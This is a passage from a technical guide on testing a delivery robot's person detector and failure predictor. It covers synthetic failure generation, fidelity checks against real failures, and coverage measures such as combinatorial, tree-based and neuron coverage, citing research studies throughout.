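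The opposite mistake is to group conditions that cause different perception failures under one value. "Wet lens" in the robot's grid includes both raindrops and the condensation that forms when cold glass meets warm, damp air. Drops distort small patches of the image, while condensation lowers the contrast everywhere. Suppose the predictor flags 95% of the misses that occur with drops on the lens but only 40% of those that occur with condensation. If all the wet-lens images were made with a spray bottle, the cell would count as covered, and its high score would reflect only the performance with drops.

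The developer should split a value when the mechanism differs or when the predictor's results within it fall into separate groups. Making condensation a fourth lens state raises the grid from 720 to 960 combinations. If tests show that perception fails in the same way for two of the five appearance values under the conditions tried, merging them reduces the grid to 768.

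## Making the failures and checking that they resemble real ones

To turn a list of conditions into a test set, the developer needs images or simulated runs in which the detector fails. These are easy to produce, since a short program can add rain to thousands of photographs overnight. The developer also has to show that the detector and the predictor respond to the synthetic rain as they would to real rain, which may be true for one condition or detector but not another.

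### Three ways to make a failure

| Method | How it makes a failure | What the developer controls | What it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | Alters the pixels of a real, labelled photograph | The type and strength of the damage, in an unchanged scene | Failures that come from the scene itself, such as an unusual outline or a reflection from wet paving |
| Rendered simulation | Computes an image from models of objects, materials, light and camera | The position of everything, one factor at a time, over a whole approach | Effects that the simulator's builders left out |
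| Generative model | Draws or continues an image or video, guided by text, a layout or a motion | The general content, but only loosely the exact result | Dependable labels, and events that were rare in its training data |

Image corruption keeps the scene fixed, so if a detector finds a person in the clean photograph and misses the same person in the corrupted one, the corruption caused the miss. The labels may still need correcting. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) applied 23 corruptions to crowd photographs to test models that count people. Seven of these, such as cropping and occlusion, can take people out of view, so Hasan and Peng removed the matching labels, typically about 9% of the heads. Otherwise, a model would lose points for not counting people who are no longer in the picture.

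A corruption may also look right but have the wrong cause. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses blur as its example. Defocus depends on how far away each object is, motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open, and smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the image. A detector that works on images with a library's "Gaussian blur" may still fail when the lens is out of focus. The team also tested imitations of real camera faults and found abrupt failures that the usual corruptions represent poorly.

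Many corruption tools treat each image separately, which is a problem for a moving robot. Noise that changes with every frame may hide a person for a fraction of a second, while mud stays on the lens for the robot's whole approach. The developer therefore has to hold the damage steady across a sequence of images. Some conditions are simpler to stage physically. Spraying water on the real lens is slow, but the light then passes through real drops.

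A simulator can run the whole approach, with the robot braking in response to its detections. But detectors trained on rendered images often do much worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this gap to differences in object appearance, surroundings, sensor, background and scene composition.

Generative models can produce more varied images, but these may not show the failure the developer wanted. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. They altered the actions in recordings of successful runs, then ran the altered versions in a simulator to see which failed. A model with only standard training gave success-like scores to 80% of 484 failing sequences. Further training on verified failures and successes cut this share to 30–43%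 in four separately trained models. In the model that reached 30%, the share of successful runs wrongly scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

A person detector's failures are easy to verify. The developer runs the detector on each generated image and counts the image as a failure only if the detector misses a person who is actually in it. Someone has to check at least a sample of the images by eye, because an image generator prompted for a pedestrian in strong glare may leave out the pedestrian.

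### Setting the severity

Corruption libraries commonly offer five levels of severity, but the levels have no common unit. Becker and colleagues measured them with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the damaged image is closer to the original. At level 3, JPEG compression averaged 26.7 decibels and Gaussian noise 15.8, which means the noise produced roughly twelve times the squared error. For one distortion that warps the image, level 3 was closer to the original than level 1. A reviewer therefore learns very little from "severity 3" in a safety case.

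Hasan and Peng calibrated their three levels in four ways:

- For low light and video compression, they used settings with a direct meaning, such as an exposure multiplier.
- For effects whose impact depends on the size of people in the image, they scaled the damage to the typical spacing between neighbouring heads.
- For rain and snow, they measured labelled photographs of real weather. They kept the contrast and saturation of synthetic rain, and the brightness and saturation of synthetic snow, within the ranges they found there.
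- They reviewed sample images to check that the labelled heads were still visible.

All four would work for the delivery robot. For example, the developer could scale raindrops to the width of a person in the image and match the contrast of synthetic rain to photographs from the robot's camera.

A synthetic failure that looks like a real one does not necessarily affect a model in the same way. Hasan and Peng state that their model rankings may not hold for real images, even for the weather they calibrated. Two images can have the same average contrast even if one has thin streaks everywhere and the other has a single drop over a person's legs.

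More severe corruption does not always make the task harder either. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested software that estimates a vehicle's path from its camera images. As they increased synthetic rain from the weakest level to the strongest, one tracker's error fell from 112 to 88 metres. The corruption changed which image details remained usable, and they do not take the result as a sign that the tracker improves in heavier rain.

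A developer can reasonably tune a generator by adjusting the severity until the detector misses as many people in synthetic rain as in real rain. Because the tuning produced that agreement, it is not evidence that the generator is faithful. To check that, the developer needs other real images that were not used in the tuning.

### What "it transfers" can mean

Developers often say that synthetic tests transfer to the real world, which can mean any of three things, in rough order of strength:

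- **Ranking:** if one model does better than another on synthetic images, it also does better on real ones.
- **Rate:** a model fails as often on synthetic images as on real ones.
- **Flagging:** a predictor trained on manufactured failures flags the same real failures as one would expect from its synthetic test.

The ranking claim is enough to choose between two detectors. Estimating how often the robot will miss people requires the rate claim, and the coverage argument for a predictor requires the flagging claim.

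Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Suppose the detector misses the volunteer in 14 of 200 real approaches and in 14 of their 200 rendered copies, but misses the volunteer in both versions of only three approaches. The miss rates are equal, but most of the failures differ, so a predictor trained on the rendered misses may have learned little about the real ones.

### Rankings that hold on average and fail for fog

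Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of the ranking claim in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. All had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The team scored each model on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

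| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit to the other explains. This share is 75% for snow but only 12% for fog, so scores on synthetic fog would give a developer very little information for choosing a detector for foggy streets.

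The average hides this because most of the 15 corruptions, such as the several kinds of noise and blur, have nothing to do with fog. A model that is good in general will probably do well on most of them and on most real weather, so the average can correlate well even if the scores for one condition hardly correlate. A safety case for the detector's robustness in fog needs the fog correlation of 0.349, and quoting the average's 0.759 instead would mislead a reviewer.

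The last row of the table also shows that the name of a corruption is poor evidence of what it represents. Synthetic frost, made by laying a picture of ice over the image, was a better guide to real fog than synthetic fog was.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. Their result cannot support the rate claim, because correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. If every model scored 20 points lower in real fog than in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1.

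Thomas and colleagues made 115 corrupted versions of one drive and compared two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. The ranking depended on the type of corruption. With simple changes to the pixels, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons. With corruptions that accounted for depth and scene structure, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33. A developer could therefore have picked either tracker, depending on which set of corruptions they used.

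They then compared the trackers on real drives. DROID-SLAM was better by 16 metres in real rain, compared with 18 in synthetic rain. It was also better in winter, as synthetic fog had suggested. Synthetic changes in brightness and contrast had favoured DROID-SLAM by 5.5 metres, but DPVO was better by 10.9 metres on a real evening drive. Agreement in two of three conditions is weak support for the synthetic tests, because each real condition was a single drive on a different route, and the ranking of the trackers changed between routes even with clean images.

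The evidence is worse for failure rates. Thomas and colleagues found that none of their synthetic conditions predicted the size of the real error. They did not expect a match, because the synthetic and real runs used different routes and cameras. A developer who wants to support a claim about failure rates has to remove those differences by pairing each synthetic run with a real one.

### Whether the system used the same evidence

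*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) distinguishes three ways a synthetic copy can resemble a real image: similar pixels, similar features inside the network and similar outputs. It also proves that similar pixels guarantee similar outputs if the network is robust to changes at least as large as the difference between the two images. Many networks are not that robust, so a photorealistic copy can still produce a different output than the real image does.

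Similar outputs may not be enough either. A detector could miss a person in a real image because of glare on the ground, and miss the same person in the rendered copy because the coat has an unnatural texture. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, proposed a measure for this, called decisive-feature fidelity. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, then tested it more strictly. It compares the parts of each image that the output depends on, as follows:

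1. Take a real image and a synthetic image of the same scene from the same viewpoint.
2. Run the perception system on the real image, with its weights frozen, and reduce its output to one number s, such as the steering angle.
3. Search for a small change to the image that would shift this number by 0.1 to a target t. Starting from the original image x, the search adjusts an altered image x′ to minimise (s(x′) − t)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × TV(x′). The second term penalises large changes, and TV, the total variation, penalises speckled ones.
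4. Record how much each pixel changed. The result is a map of the places that mattered most to the output.
5. Make the same kind of map for the synthetic image.
6. Average both maps over a grid of 16 × 16 squares, and take the mean squared difference between them. A small value means that the system relied on similar parts of the two images.

The 2026 test used 96 real images from KITTI, a set of recordings from a car. Virtual KITTI 2 recreates the scenes in these images in simulation, with the same camera path. Ten image generators each made a synthetic counterpart for every real image. Three frozen systems processed the pairs. One predicted the steering angle, one marked the drivable area, and one marked lane lines.

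Checking a synthetic image's appearance and output revealed almost nothing about whether the evidence matched. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, output similarity would have a strong negative correlation with the distance between the maps. The correlation was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. In 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%), the synthetic image seemed faithful by its appearance and output while the maps were far apart. The figure would have been 13.5% if passing those checks were unrelated to the distance between the maps.

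Comparing the generators by appearance and by output also gave conflicting results. The team classed the generator whose images were furthest from their targets as failed. Yet it had the highest agreement with the real images on the drivable area, so a developer who chose generators by that score would have picked it.

A weak correlation could also mean that the measure is mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering model to read the angle from a small patch planted in a corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. On test images, the two copies matched the original model's output equally well. The distance between the maps was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch, and that copy's map was concentrated on the patch.

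The measure is not reliable enough to use alone. The main test covered only three scenes. When the team made the maps by another standard method, the results correlated closely with the original maps for the drivable area (0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The measure is therefore more useful for screening many images than for judging one. The 2025 study reported that tuning a generator with the measure improved the generator's fidelity, but the 2026 study, which retrained whole generators under a stricter test, found no significant improvement.

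Safaei and colleagues recommend a rule that suits a safety case. A large distance can be grounds for rejecting synthetic evidence, but a small one removes only a single concern and does not show that the system is safe. For the delivery robot, the number in step 2 could be the detector's confidence that a person is standing where the volunteer stands. The developer could run the same procedure on the predictor, using its failure score, to see whether it raised the flag because of the glare or because of something that only the generator produces. Each map took about a second to compute, so most of the work is in collecting the pairs.

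### Training a predictor on manufactured failures

Researchers have done most of the direct tests of the flagging claim on robot arms, training a model to watch a task and report failures. The results suggest that manufactured failures help most when combined with real data.

*I-FailSense* (2025) describes a failure detector for such tasks. When the team trained it entirely in simulation and applied it to real recordings, it recognised successes better, but its recall, the share of real failures it caught, dropped significantly, which is the wrong direction for a safety case. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of different training data more fully. They altered successful runs to produce over 36,000 examples, about half of them failures. In a simulator, they changed the robot's actions so that it grasped the wrong object or closed its gripper in the wrong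 place. With real recordings, they changed only the written instruction, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. They also altered the robot's plans, for example by removing a step.

The table shows the resulting accuracy on three sets of real images.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure training | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
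| Simulated only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Altered real recordings only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Simulated failures alone helped a little on one set and clearly hurt performance on another. The combination was best on all three sets, though it also contained more examples than either part.

Pacaud and colleagues measured accuracy and also checked whether the mix of failure types they had manufactured was realistic. They ran an existing robot controller on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures per task by hand, and found a similar mix. Because the tasks were simulated, this doesn't show whether a physical robot would fail in the same proportions. A delivery-robot developer could usefully run the same check on logged misses.

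In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) used a world model to make failures for a two-armed robot that moved reels of electronic components onto a stack. They took the motion from a recorded failure, the "donor", and transferred it into a successful recording, the "host". The world model then generated video of what would follow. From 108 attempts they selected 75 clips, using 23 donors and 26 hosts. They labelled each clip by what it showed, which in six cases was a different failure from the one intended.

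They tested the detector on a separate session of real recordings:

| Training data | Failure events detected | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

This result is encouraging because the second detector caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms, but it is small, and Santhosh and colleagues call it preliminary. Even if the second detector caught every event the first one did plus five more, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The two detectors also differed in the number of training steps and the share of failure-free examples, so the clips may not explain the whole difference.

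The more important limit for a coverage argument is that every generated failure reuses a recorded motion. The clips show pickup misses, slips and handover drops in new surroundings, but the training recordings already contained all three types. A drop during transport occurred in the test session, and the team excluded it because it fit none of these types. The method widens the range of contexts far more than the range of failures. The Guardian method covers more types because its designers could write any alteration they thought of, but it cannot include failures they did not anticipate.

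Both studies concern manipulation failures rather than perception failures. The difference matters because a dropped reel is visible in the video, whereas the image may look ordinary when a person detector misses someone. The predictor then has to identify the other model's error.

Visual inspection in factories is a somewhat closer comparison, because its models look for unusual images. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) reports on a classifier trained on synthetic defects in reusable transport crates. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on real defects. Adding 5% of the real defects to its training raised this to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88. On a set of plain textures, however, training on synthetic defects alone worked as well as training on real ones. The paper also compares the directions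 in which synthetic and real defects moved an image in the model's feature space. Transfer was worse when the angle between the two directions was wider, so measuring that angle may be a quick first check on a new generator.

For perception itself, the nearest test is the degradation monitor of Becker and colleagues. Its scores were lower in real weather than on strong synthetic damage, and adding synthetic weather to its training consistently improved them in real heavy snow, fog and rain. But Becker and colleagues say the monitor does not predict whether the detector will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues did predict missed people, but they trained on natural misses. None of these studies trains a predictor on manufactured misses of people and then counts how many real misses it flags. The delivery robot's developer has to run that test.

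### A procedure for checking each condition

The check compares the predictor's results on real and manufactured misses, one condition at a time:

1. Set the tolerance before seeing any results. For example, the share of real misses flagged may be at most ten percentage points below the share of manufactured misses flagged.
2. Collect real approaches in the condition, over several days and with several volunteers. Set some aside for tuning the generator, and keep the rest for the check.
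3. Make a synthetic copy of each approach in the check, with the same position, viewpoint and light.
4. Run the frozen detector on both. Compare how often it misses the person, and whether it does so in the same approaches.
5. Compare the share of misses that the predictor flags in the real and the manufactured versions.
6. Remove the manufactured failures from the evidence if they fall outside the tolerance.

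Suppose the predictor flags 95% of a large number of manufactured misses in low sun on a wet pavement. The tolerance then requires evidence that it flags at least 85% of real ones. With 60 real misses, it has to flag at least 56. A predictor with a true rate of 95% passes this test about 82% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% passes about 4% of the time. With only 19 real misses, the predictor would have to flag all of them, and even one with a true rate of 95% would do that only 38% of the time.

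In the staged approaches, the detector missed the volunteer 14 times in 200, so 60 misses would take about 860 approaches, which is a lot of work for one condition but possible. In low sun on dry paving, where it missed once in 200, 60 misses would take about 12,000 approaches. The developer will therefore have to concentrate on the conditions that cause the most misses. These calculations assume that the misses are independent, and 60 misses of the same volunteer on one afternoon provide much less evidence than 60 spread over a winter.

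Some results of the check could look like this:

| Manufactured failures | Manufactured misses flagged | Real misses flagged | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, rendered with reflective paving | 95% | 57 of 60 | Keep |
| Rain, drawn as streaks | 95% | 41 of 60 | Remove |
| Glass beside the person, generated | 93% | 9 of 9 | Undecided |

The glass result looks perfect, but nine out of nine only supports a claim that the predictor flags at least 72% of such misses.

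For rain, the developer could replace the drawn streaks with images taken through a sprayed lens. Suppose the predictor flags 70% of the misses in these images, close to the 68% it flags in real rain. The sprayed images are then the better test, even though the predictor does worse on them, because they show a weakness that did not appear with the drawn streaks. Confirming the agreement would take more than 60 real misses, since a rate near 70% varies more from sample to sample than one near 95%.

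The manufactured failures in the test should come from a different generator than those in the training set. A predictor can learn to flag traces of the generator, such as a texture or a sharp edge around an inserted object. It would then score well on further images from the same generator by detecting traces that real street images don't contain. Becker and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by testing on a different family of corruptions from the one they trained on.

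Pacaud and colleagues tested their model, Guardian, on the UR5-Fail set. The execution failures in this set came from a real robot, but the team produced the faulty plans with the same method as their training data. Guardian scored 0.89 on the plans and 0.77 on the execution failures. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without this training, also scored 0.77 on execution. The tasks differ, so the shared method may not account for the whole gap between Guardian's scores, but only the execution score tests whether its training transfers to failures that nobody constructed.

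Generators with different names may not be independent. All ten in the study by Safaei and colleagues, for example, started from the same base model and could share its tendencies. It is safer to combine different methods, such as a renderer for training and staged photographs for testing. These may still produce the same kinds of failure, so using them does not replace withholding a whole failure type.

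A simple control can show whether a predictor is reacting to how images were made. The developer generates harmless scenes, such as an ordinary adult on a dry pavement at noon, and confirms that the detector finds the person. If the predictor flags 30% of these scenes but only 2% of similar real photographs, it is reacting to the generator.

Rain stays on the list even if its manufactured failures are rejected. The images may still be useful for training a predictor, as synthetic weather was for the degradation monitor, provided that the predictor improves on real test images. They still wouldn't be good evidence of how it will perform.

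The check applies only to the detector and predictor tested. Thomas and colleagues compared two ways of making synthetic fog and found that stronger fog affected DPVO in much the same order with both methods (a correlation of 0.90), but this was not true for DROID-SLAM (−0.20). A generator that is faithful for one system may therefore mislead for another. After each update, the developer has to run the new version on the stored pairs and collect more real misses if the new detector no longer misses enough of the old ones.

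## Measuring how much of the list the failure set covers

After the developer removes the manufactured failures that don't match real ones, some conditions on the list may have no failures left, so the developer has to measure how much of the list the remaining set covers.

A coverage measure needs a known total to divide by, and 100% has to be achievable. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes both requirements from earlier work on testing autonomous robots. A count of simulated runs does not qualify because the developer can always add more, and neither does a count of failures found, because nobody knows how many exist. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) adds that extra tests should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not affect it.

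The measure also needs a link to failure, so that raising it tends to expose more of the system's weaknesses. Without that link, a measure could meet all the earlier requirements and still be useless. For example, the share of letters in the alphabet that begin at least one image's file name has a known total and can reach 100%, but it has nothing to do with missed people.

The developer also has to decide when a cell of the robot's grid counts as covered. A cell may contain no manufactured failures because nobody tried to make one or because the detector found the person every time, and the developer should record these cases separately. If the detector finds the person in each of 300 independent images from a cell, its miss rate on such images is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is a reasonable test of the detector in that cell, but it produces no misses on which to test the predictor.

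### Counting examples of each condition

Tag-based coverage measures whether a set has enough examples of each category under each condition, or "tag". De Gelder and colleagues defined it for categories of driving scenario, but types of failure can take their place. If N(L, C) is the number of examples of type C with tag L, and the developer wants n examples of each, then

coverage(n) = [sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all tags and types] / (n × number of tags × number of types).

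Suppose the robot's set contains these failures:

| Type of miss | Low sun | Wet lens | Reflective background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing in the path | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Person stepping into the path | 12 | 0 | 10 |

If one example per entry is enough, the set covers five of the six entries, or 83%. If the developer requires ten, the sum is 10 + 10 + 4 + 10 + 0 + 10 = 44 out of 60, or 73%. The cap at n prevents the 25 wet-lens examples in the first row from making up for the missing ones in the second. Without the cap, the set's 61 failures would give a coverage of 102%.

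A high score shows that the set has enough examples of each listed condition, but those conditions may never appear together. In this example, all 22 low-sun failures could be on dry pavement.

De Gelder and colleagues tried their measures on HighD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one and searched the recordings for ten categories of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in. They used 18 tags for the type, position and movement of nearby vehicles. Every tag had at least ten examples in every category, so tag-based coverage was 100% for n = 10.

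They also found that about 25% of the recorded time instants belonged to none of the ten categories. At those moments, either no nearby vehicle was doing anything the categories described or there was no other vehicle. The tag-based score could not show this gap because its denominator includes only the categories on the list.

Adding a category for driving without a vehicle ahead would have raised the coverage of time to 100%. That seems reasonable here, but de Gelder and colleagues warn that two very general categories, motorway and non-motorway driving, could also give 100% while leaving out important information. For the delivery robot, comparing logged misses with the trace table is a more useful check. If 30 of 120 logged misses fit none of the table's rows, a quarter of the logged misses have no listed cause, even if every row has plenty of images.

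### Counting combinations

Combinatorial coverage is the share of valid combinations that appear in a set. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it for combinations of t values:

coverage = (t-way combinations in the set) / (all valid t-way combinations).

For the robot's grid, t = 5 gives the 720 full combinations, and t = 2 gives pairs of values. Lighting and precipitation form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, lighting and lens state form 4 × 3 = 12, and so on. Across all ten pairs of attributes, the total is

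16 + 12 + 12 + 20 + 12 + 12 + 20 + 9 + 15 + 15 = 143.

Each test has one value for every attribute, so it covers ten pairs at once. The developer still needs at least 20 tests, because lighting and appearance alone form 20 pairs and each test can cover only one of them. A carefully arranged set of 20 tests, called a covering array, covers all 143 pairs. The plan of 15 tests that changed one attribute at a time covers only 66 pairs, or 46%.

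If two listed values always cause a failure when they occur together, tests that cover every pair will produce that failure at least once. They can still miss failures that need three values. Suppose the detector misses people only when low sun, a wet pavement and a dirty lens coincide. The 20 tests include each pair of these values, but possibly in three different tests that each lack the third value, so the detector could pass every test. The grid has 533 combinations of three values. Twenty tests can cover at most 200 of them, and covering them all takes at least 80 tests.

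The word "always" in the claim matters too. In the staged approaches, the detector missed the volunteer in 14 of 200 attempts with low sun on a wet pavement. At that rate, a single test has a 93% chance of showing no miss, and the developer would need 42 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The argument for testing small combinations is based on conventional software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and almost none need more than six. It recommends testing combinations of four to six values for strong assurance. A learned vision model may not follow this pattern. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few factors, and that earlier uses of it in deep learning did not try to predict how combined conditions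 affect a model.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how many failures pairwise testing misses. They tested four models on 1,500 questions about images. Each image could have one of five kinds of damage, and each question one of five kinds of text error, such as typos, each at one of four strengths. They ran every question under all 400 combinations, so they could see exactly what a smaller set of tests would have missed.

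For the two Qwen models in the study, 26–29% of the questions that passed every test with a single change failed at least one test with both. Fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions failed, so an average over all tests would have made the problem look negligible. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests:

| Choice of 25 tests | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53–57% |
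| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

The pairwise arrays covered every pair of values for the kind and strength of each change but missed more than 40% of the affected questions. Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures, since 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed some other combination.

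Answering questions is a different task from detecting people, so these percentages may not apply to the robot. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer with a limited budget could sensibly start with combinations on which earlier detectors failed, then add tests until every pair is covered.

A developer can also compare the manufactured set with street trials. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a measure for this called set difference coverage, the share of combinations in one set that another set lacks. Suppose the trials recorded 110 of the 143 pairs, and 11 of those are missing from the manufactured set. The set difference coverage is then 10%, and the developer should probably add these 11 pairs first, since the robot has already encountered them.

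### Trees of situations

A grid works well when any value can occur with any other, but some features of a situation depend on others. For instance, a vehicle may approach the robot on a road crossing but seldom in the middle of a pavement. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges such features in a tree, so that a feature applies only on the branch where it makes sense. Each feature is a logical formula that software can check against a recorded drive. Every possible combination of features is a scenario class, and coverage is the share of classes that the recordings contain.

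Their example is a car at a junction. The car turns left or goes straight, with or without oncoming traffic, and with or without a pedestrian on the crossing, which makes 2³ = 8 classes. A single recording contains one of them, so its coverage is 12.5%.

A tree for the delivery robot could start with its location. The pavement branch has six classes, because a person can be standing, approaching or crossing the path, and either in full view or partly hidden. The road crossing branch has eight, depending on whether there is a signal, an approaching vehicle and a person ahead. The tree therefore has 14 classes, whereas a grid of all the same features would have 96, most of them meaningless. If street trials contain nine of the 14, coverage is 64%, and the software can list the five missing classes.

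The formulas can also refer to time. Schallau and colleagues include an operator for properties that hold in at least a given fraction of frames. The developer could use it to distinguish approaches in which the detector missed the person in 80% of frames from those with a brief, harmless miss. The developer couldn't make this distinction with tags or a grid of single images.

Full tree coverage shows that the recordings contain every listed kind of situation, but not how the detector performs across the distances, speeds and light levels within each class.

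### Ranges of continuous parameters

For a continuous parameter such as the height of the sun, coverage depends on how finely the developer divides the range. The robot's "low sun" value includes heights from 0 to 15 degrees and directions up to 30 degrees on either side of the camera's direction. Steps of 5 degrees in height and 10 in direction make 3 × 6 = 18 bins, so 18 images, one in each bin, give 100% coverage. Steps of 1 degree in height and 2 in direction make 450 bins, and the same images cover only 4% of them. Parameter coverage supports the claim that the set has an example within a stated distance of every point in the range. That distance depends on the size of the bins, so the percentage is meaningless unless the bin size is given.

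GUARD, a method from the self-driving company Waabi, does not need fixed bins. According to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), it uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the result at untested points and how uncertain each estimate is. GUARD uses these estimates to map where in the range the vehicle passes and where it fails. A developer could then count a point as covered when the estimate there is certain enough.

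Waabi also uses the maps to compare two versions of its software and highlight the region where the vehicle went from passing to failing. The same comparison would be useful after each update to the robot's detector. The estimates are reliable only if the results change fairly smoothly between tested points. Lens flare, for example, can appear when the sun moves by a degree or two, so tests five degrees apart might miss it.

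### Neuron coverage and what replaced it

The measures described so far depend on conditions that people named. Researchers have also tried to measure coverage from the network itself. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage by analogy with code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that the tests run. Ten random inputs were enough to run all the code of each network in the study, but they activated less than 34% of the neurons. Neuron coverage therefore seemed to be a more demanding test. It is defined as

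neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input) / (all neurons).

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, of which four have outputs above 0 and one has an output above 0.75. The same input therefore gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Reaching 100% can also be very easy. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) cites a demonstration that needed only 25 images of handwritten digits, with small adjustments.

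The more serious doubt was whether test sets with higher neuron coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues built 2,095 test sets for eight networks, using two algorithms that alter images slightly to fool a network. They added a term that pushed the algorithms towards higher neuron coverage. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of successful attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. In 44 of 64, higher coverage was associated with less natural images.

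Those images were deliberate attacks, unlike the failures a delivery robot meets on the street. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) used natural images instead and grouped similar mistakes, so that many near-identical errors counted as one fault. Across four datasets and five networks, it found no correlation between the number of faults in a test set and its neuron coverage or the newer measures based on it. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that the early successes came from searching for adversarial images and had little to do with high coverage.

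Geometric diversity did better, and its scores rose with the number of faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran each image through a separate, pre-trained network to get a list of numbers describing its content. These lists form the rows of a matrix V, and the diversity is det(V × Vᵀ), the squared volume that the rows span. For two images whose rows have length 1, this equals sin² of the angle between the rows, which is 1 if they are at right angles and 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart.

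Geometric diversity is useful for choosing between two sets of the same size, but it isn't a coverage measure because it has no value that means full coverage. It also drops to zero if the set includes a duplicate.

NLC, a 2023 measure of coverage inside the network, uses the spread of neurons' outputs and needs no threshold. Kim and colleagues showed that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any input that does not raise the score. Kim and colleagues found that the score then depends on the order of the tests, and differed by up to 10.42% when they shuffled the same images.

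Much of the newer work measures coverage in a learned feature space, where similar images lie close together. One such measure, IDC, uses a model trained to compress images into a few features. It divides each feature into ranges and counts how many combinations of ranges from two features appear in the test set. With three features of five ranges each, there are 3 × 25 = 75 combinations, so a test set that contains 60 of them has 80% coverage. Kim and colleagues report that IDC correlates strongly with fault detection.

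Other feature-space measures can be far less demanding. Kim and colleagues grouped the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into 40 clusters, so 40 images, one from each cluster, were enough for full coverage. At best, high coverage shows that the failure set varies in the ways the feature model can represent. A model trained without images of condensation on the lens may group a fogged image with ordinary dim ones.

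Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement for neuron coverage, and some still use it. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026), for example, includes it among its metrics. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes a measure based on how images spread around the centre of their class. *ADEPT* (2026) collects representative measures in one software framework because practitioners have difficulty choosing and applying them.

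For the robot, a feature space is most useful for finding gaps that are not on the list. The developer can put street images and manufactured images through the same feature model and look for clusters that contain only street images. Someone then has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

### What companies and standards do

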